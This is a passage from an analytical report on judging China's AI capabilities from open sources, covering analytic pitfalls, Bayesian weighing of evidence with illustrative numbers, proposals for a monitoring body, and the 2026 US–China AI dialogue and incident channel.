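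The list was a better guide to state institutes. Hannas and colleagues predicted that BIGAI would lead to similar institutes, first in Shanghai and then in the provinces. Within months, Peking University opened its Wuhan institute with BIGAI's director as chief scientist. Hannas and colleagues were wrong about the order, but they understood how Chinese officials spread a model that those officials like.

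Their own review of what they had missed focused on Wuhan. They were surprised that Wuhan University's School of Information Management had ranked second in China for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, with 1,249, and first in 2015. They took this as a sign that they should have watched the city more closely. But none of the seven companies in the table comes from Wuhan, so the ranking may be better evidence that paper counts are a poor way to find leading developers.

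To find new developers, an analyst needs a second list that isn't based on reputation. It could start with organizations that own or rent many chips, are hiring engineers who have trained large models, or have released models that do well in independent tests. It would need frequent updates, since three of the seven companies were less than a year old at the end of 2023.

### Errors that recur

People often mistake plans for achievements. Khrushchev's claim about mass production misled the CIA in 1959, and the entry for Huawei on the 2022 list cites an investment plan that assumed general AI by 2030 and superintelligence later. Qian sees the same mistake when foreigners assume that Chinese developers have a data advantage because their government treats data as a strategic asset. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese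 developers still buy specialised training data. An analyst should look for what would exist if the plan had worked, such as a launcher or a test result.

Outsiders can also mistake one example for the norm. After R1, they took DeepSeek to represent Chinese AI in general, but few other Chinese start-ups shared its advantages of having a hedge fund behind it and starting with thousands of chips bought before the American export controls. Qian points to two prominent researchers who returned from America, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent. People cite them as evidence of a brain drain from America, but most of the Chinese researchers in the NeurIPS 2019 sample stayed there.

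People tend to read a lack of evidence as a sign of either weakness or secrecy, depending on what they already believe. Before 2025, many took DeepSeek's low profile to mean that it had little to show. In 1960, the US Air Force took the failure to find Soviet launch sites to mean that the Soviets had hidden them. How much an unsuccessful search should count depends on how likely it was to find something that was there. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a large programme exists. If the search had a 30 percent chance of finding such a programme, its failure should lower the analyst's estimate to 41 percent. If the search had a 90 percent chance, the estimate should fall to 9 percent.

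In early 1960 the U-2 had left large areas of the Soviet Union unphotographed, so the CIA was right that finding no launch sites didn't prove there were none. By September 1961 satellites had covered much more of the country, so the same lack of launch sites was strong evidence that the Soviets had built very few.

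## Combining the evidence into a judgement

To judge whether China has an unreleased model ahead of America's, an analyst has to combine test results, estimates of computing power and findings from the search for secret work. A common mistake is to count one fact several times because several people have published it.

A simple procedure prevents the worst mistakes.

1. State a question that somebody could eventually answer. "Is China ahead in AI?" won't do, because it names no date and no measure.
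2. List the evidence on each of four points: what China intends, what research its institutions do, what its systems can do, and what resources it has.
3. Mark the items that come from the same source.
4. For each item, write down what outsiders would see if the opposite were true. If they would see the same thing, the item doesn't help.
5. State a probability. Then state separately how much confidence it deserves.

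### Probability and confidence

US intelligence agencies separate probability from confidence under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015 to set standards for written analysis. Probability is how likely an event is, and the directive gives each range of probabilities its own wording.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 5% |
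| Very unlikely | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20 to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% |
| Likely | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely | 80 to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 99% |

Confidence describes how much good evidence the analysts have for the judgement and how well they understand the subject. Under the directive, they must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability".

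Two people can give the same probability with very different confidence. Someone about to toss a fair coin can put heads at 50 percent with high confidence, because no ordinary information would change the figure. An analyst with no idea whether DeepSeek owns more than 20,000 chips might also say 50 percent, but one genuine invoice could move that estimate close to zero or 100. A rough test of confidence is to ask how far one more good piece of evidence would move the probability.

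### Does China have a better model that it hasn't released?

A precise version of the question is whether, on 1 December 2026, any institution in China had a finished model that would have beaten every finished American model on Epoch AI's index. The comparison includes unreleased models from both countries, because comparing China's unreleased models with only America's public ones would favour China. Later launches and technical reports could at least partly settle the question.

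Every probability and ratio in this example is illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and readers who disagree should put in their own.

The analyst starts with a prior, the probability they assign before looking at the evidence. Suppose an analyst who knows that China is one of the two leading countries in AI, but hasn't seen any test results or chip counts, sets the prior at 20 percent. Lowering it because Chinese models have always trailed would count the test results twice.

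A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 1/4. For each item of evidence, the analyst estimates the chance of seeing it if China has such a model, and the chance of seeing it if China doesn't. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, L. Then

new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ …

| Type of evidence | Item | Chance if China leads | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
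| Intentions | The five-year plan mentions AGI | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Research | Chinese institutions publish many AI papers | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Resources | American companies have several times the computing power | 30% | 90% | 1/3 |
| Systems | The best released Chinese models trail by six or seven months | 15% | 75% | 1/5 |
| Systems | No leak or other public sign of a leading model | 60% | 90% | 2/3 |

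The first two items don't affect the judgement, although people often cite them as signs that China may be ahead. Outsiders would see the same plans and papers if it weren't.

The public lag is stronger evidence against a hidden, better model than the lack of a leak is. A company with a better model would usually want to sell it, but a project can go unreported for a long time, as the lithography machine in Shenzhen did for most of a year. Even if no such model exists, the chance of seeing no sign of one is below 100 percent, because false rumours are common.

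Multiplying everything gives 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/5 × 2/3 = 1/90, or a probability of about 1.1 percent.

The chip shortage affects how likely the lag is even if we assume that China leads, so the items are not independent, as that calculation requires. If China leads despite having few chips, the lead probably comes from a small project with an unusual method. The companies whose models outsiders test would release the same models with or without that project, so their lag is weaker evidence against a Chinese lead. Suppose that, given the shortage of chips, the chance of seeing the lag is 40 percent if China leads and 80 percent if it doesn't. The ratio for the lag then rises from 1/5 to 1/2, and the final probability is about 2.7 percent.

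Ignoring shared sources causes a much bigger error. For example, ChinaTalk's and 80,000 Hours' figures for the lag seem to rely on Epoch AI's index. An analyst who treated all three as separate findings would multiply by 1/5 three times.

| Treatment of the evidence | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the lag three times | 1/2,250 | 0.04% |
| Counts it once, as independent of the chip shortage | 1/90 | 1.1% |
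| Allows for the link between the lag and the chips | 1/36 | 2.7% |

The triple count makes a hidden lead look about 60 times less likely than the most careful version does.

The prior matters too. The most careful version divides the odds by nine, whatever they were at the start. An analyst who began at 5 percent would end at 0.6 percent, and one who began at 50 percent would end at 10 percent. A report should therefore state the prior, and its conclusion might read:

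> There is almost no chance (about 3 percent) that an institution in China had a finished model ahead of every American one on 1 December 2026. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because independent tests of released models are good, but outsiders have few ways to detect a small project that uses a new method.

One credible leak would change the estimate a lot, so confidence in it isn't high. Suppose a reporter with a strong record cites two insiders who describe such a model, and the analyst thinks this report is ten times as likely if the model exists as if it doesn't. The probability would rise from 2.7 to 22 percent.

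An analyst who writes "very unlikely" without numbers has made the same guesses as one who gives them, but readers can't see what they were. If the numbers are given, a critic who thinks a Chinese company would happily hide a lead can change the 15 percent to 50 and recalculate the result. Some readers will object that invented numbers make a guess look like a measurement. They are right if the analyst picks the numbers to reach an answer already chosen, in which case the arithmetic adds nothing. It helps to have two people write down their ratios separately before either of them multiplies anything.

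Officials should also say beforehand what probability would change their decision. If they would act the same way at 1 percent and at 10 percent, there is no point in arguing about the prior. Qian argues that American anxiety about China is more about psychology than capability, because the threat people perceive determines how large a lead they want. If so, even an estimate close to zero would not reassure some officials.

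### When the evidence isn't enough

A second question is whether brain-inspired systems in China became better at unfamiliar tasks between 2022 and 2026. Outsiders can read plenty about this research, but hardly any of it answers the question.

In 2020 CSET studied 352 Chinese papers on brain-inspired AI, with an average publication date of 2016. Its 2023 collection had 850 papers, dating on average from 2021. These counts don't show that the research more than doubled in five years, because a computer selected the first sample, people chose the second by hand, and the categories differed. Even a real doubling would show more effort, not necessarily better systems.

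CSET also found Chinese papers in every area it expected to support general AI. Scientists would publish those papers whether their systems were improving quickly or hardly at all, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An analyst who thought progress 10 percent likely and a colleague who thought it 60 percent likely could both read all 850 papers and still disagree about as much as before.

A report on this question shouldn't say "50 percent", because readers would take that for a finding. It could say:

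Chinese institutions are almost certainly doing serious research on brain-inspired AI. Public evidence does not show whether their systems are becoming more general, so this report gives no probability that they are. An independent test on tasks the developers had not seen would be the most useful new evidence.

If an official insists on a number, the analyst can give the range from 10 to 60 percent and explain that it reflects what the analysts believed before they started. The report should also avoid the phrase "no sign of progress". It is true but sounds reassuring, and nobody has run a test that would be likely to detect progress.

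### Who should do this work

In 2023 CSET called for a permanent body, staffed by professional analysts, to monitor foreign science from open sources and link the federal government with universities and policy institutes. CSET argued that the United States and its allies couldn't gather enough detail to make rational decisions about AI, and that its own method took too much labour to continue without automation and a larger sponsor. It also cited the example of China, which it said runs the world's most comprehensive open-source operation for science and technology and considers open sources more productive than its other sources.

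William Hannas, the study's lead author, used to be the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China. He knows the work well, but people in his field would also benefit from the new body.

Governments have since built parts of what CSET wanted. In March 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA published a two-year strategy for open-source intelligence. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the intelligence agencies to work with CAISI and others to collect and share information on foreign frontier AI projects. CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI also do some of the work. None of these seems to be the body CSET had in mind. CAISI and UK AISI mainly test models, and the intelligence agencies keep most of their findings secret.

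The cost depends mostly on scope. Hannas and colleagues thought eleven people could keep watch on Chinese AI. If each cost $250,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the total would be $2.75 million a year. But CSET wanted the new body to cover all breakthrough technologies, and other countries as well as China. Covering ten technologies in ten countries with teams of the same size would take 1,100 people and $275 million a year. It would make sense to start with AI in China and expand only if the results were useful.

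Bias is a more serious objection. A body whose budget depends on a foreign threat has a reason to find one, as the US Air Force had during the missile gap. The body could also understate the threat, if its academics needed good relations with Chinese institutions to do their research. Publishing forecasts would help expose either bias. Each January, for instance, the body could predict the capability lag for the following December, and a year later anyone could check the prediction.

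Several groups already test models and count chips, so the complaint about duplication has some merit. But a second index built from different tests would be worth paying for, because so many published estimates of the lag rely on one index. A systematic reading of Chinese theses would also be worth funding.

### Making the research easier to see

Monitoring relies on what China makes public, so CSET also proposed ways to make more research visible. It welcomed contact with Chinese scientists working on advanced AI and said their links with foreign institutions should be "captured, characterized, prioritized, and encouraged" as a basis for discussing shared concerns such as safety.

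Monitoring Chinese researchers may make it harder to establish contact with them. A scientist in Beijing who hears that an American centre ranks Chinese researchers by their foreign contacts could reasonably suspect intelligence work, and China's exit rules have given him more reason to be careful since September 2026. It would be safer for the monitoring body to use only published material and leave contact to safety researchers.

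CSET's argument for open journals applies to both countries. Open publication exposes poor or fake scholarship, and CSET regards it as a fair return for foreign collaboration. A country that can't read a rival's research is likely to try to steal it, which leads the rival to hide more. The argument is plausible, but it applies mainly to universities and institutes. Moonshot, for example, would not have published its training data in a journal anyway.

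Outsiders could learn more about companies through joint testing. American and Chinese government testers could agree on a set of tasks, run them on the same open-weight model and compare scores. Neither side would have to hand over a model, and officials in Beijing might believe a low score more readily if their own testers had also got it. Closed models would be much harder to test jointly, since each government would have to let the other's testers test its companies' best systems.

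### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not yet about joint tests. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement that the first dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both statements. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement said "in November 2026".

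It is unclear whether that exchange took place as planned. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round was due on 27 November, but no account of it seems to have appeared by early December.

Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication about safety risks and said that AI must stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

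That agreement is hard to assess from outside. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

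The incident channel could reveal more than the summits, at least to governments. If an AI agent from an unreleased Chinese model broke into an American website, the US government might first learn of the model from a notification through the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo names such unauthorised access as a likely trigger. He says both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to pass on. He also thinks the channel's survival depends on protecting sensitive information. Governments will probably report more if they trust each other to keep the reports confidential, but then the public may learn very little.

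The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either government has publicly come to joint testing, but sharing testing methods wouldn't give either side access to the other's models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks anything like an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

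### Does openness give technology away?

VOA reports that Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China. Openness can transfer technology. A paper that explains a training method helps anyone who reads it, and a joint project can teach a foreign partner things that no paper contains. The country that is behind usually has more to learn, and in language models in 2026 that country is China.

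The risk varies widely between proposals. A rival can learn from a test score how good a model is, but almost nothing about how to build one. Sharing the test itself is riskier, because a developer could train on the questions, and people could learn how to carry out attacks from a detailed hacking test. Joint research on training methods would transfer the most know-how. Some technology also flows from China to the West, as it did when Mistral built on DeepSeek's GRPO.

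CSET supports openness but warns against one-sided restrictions and against agreements that rely on trust and can't be verified. A good first agreement would cover access to theses. Each country could open the same kinds of thesis to the other's universities, and a librarian on either side could check in a few minutes whether the other had done so.
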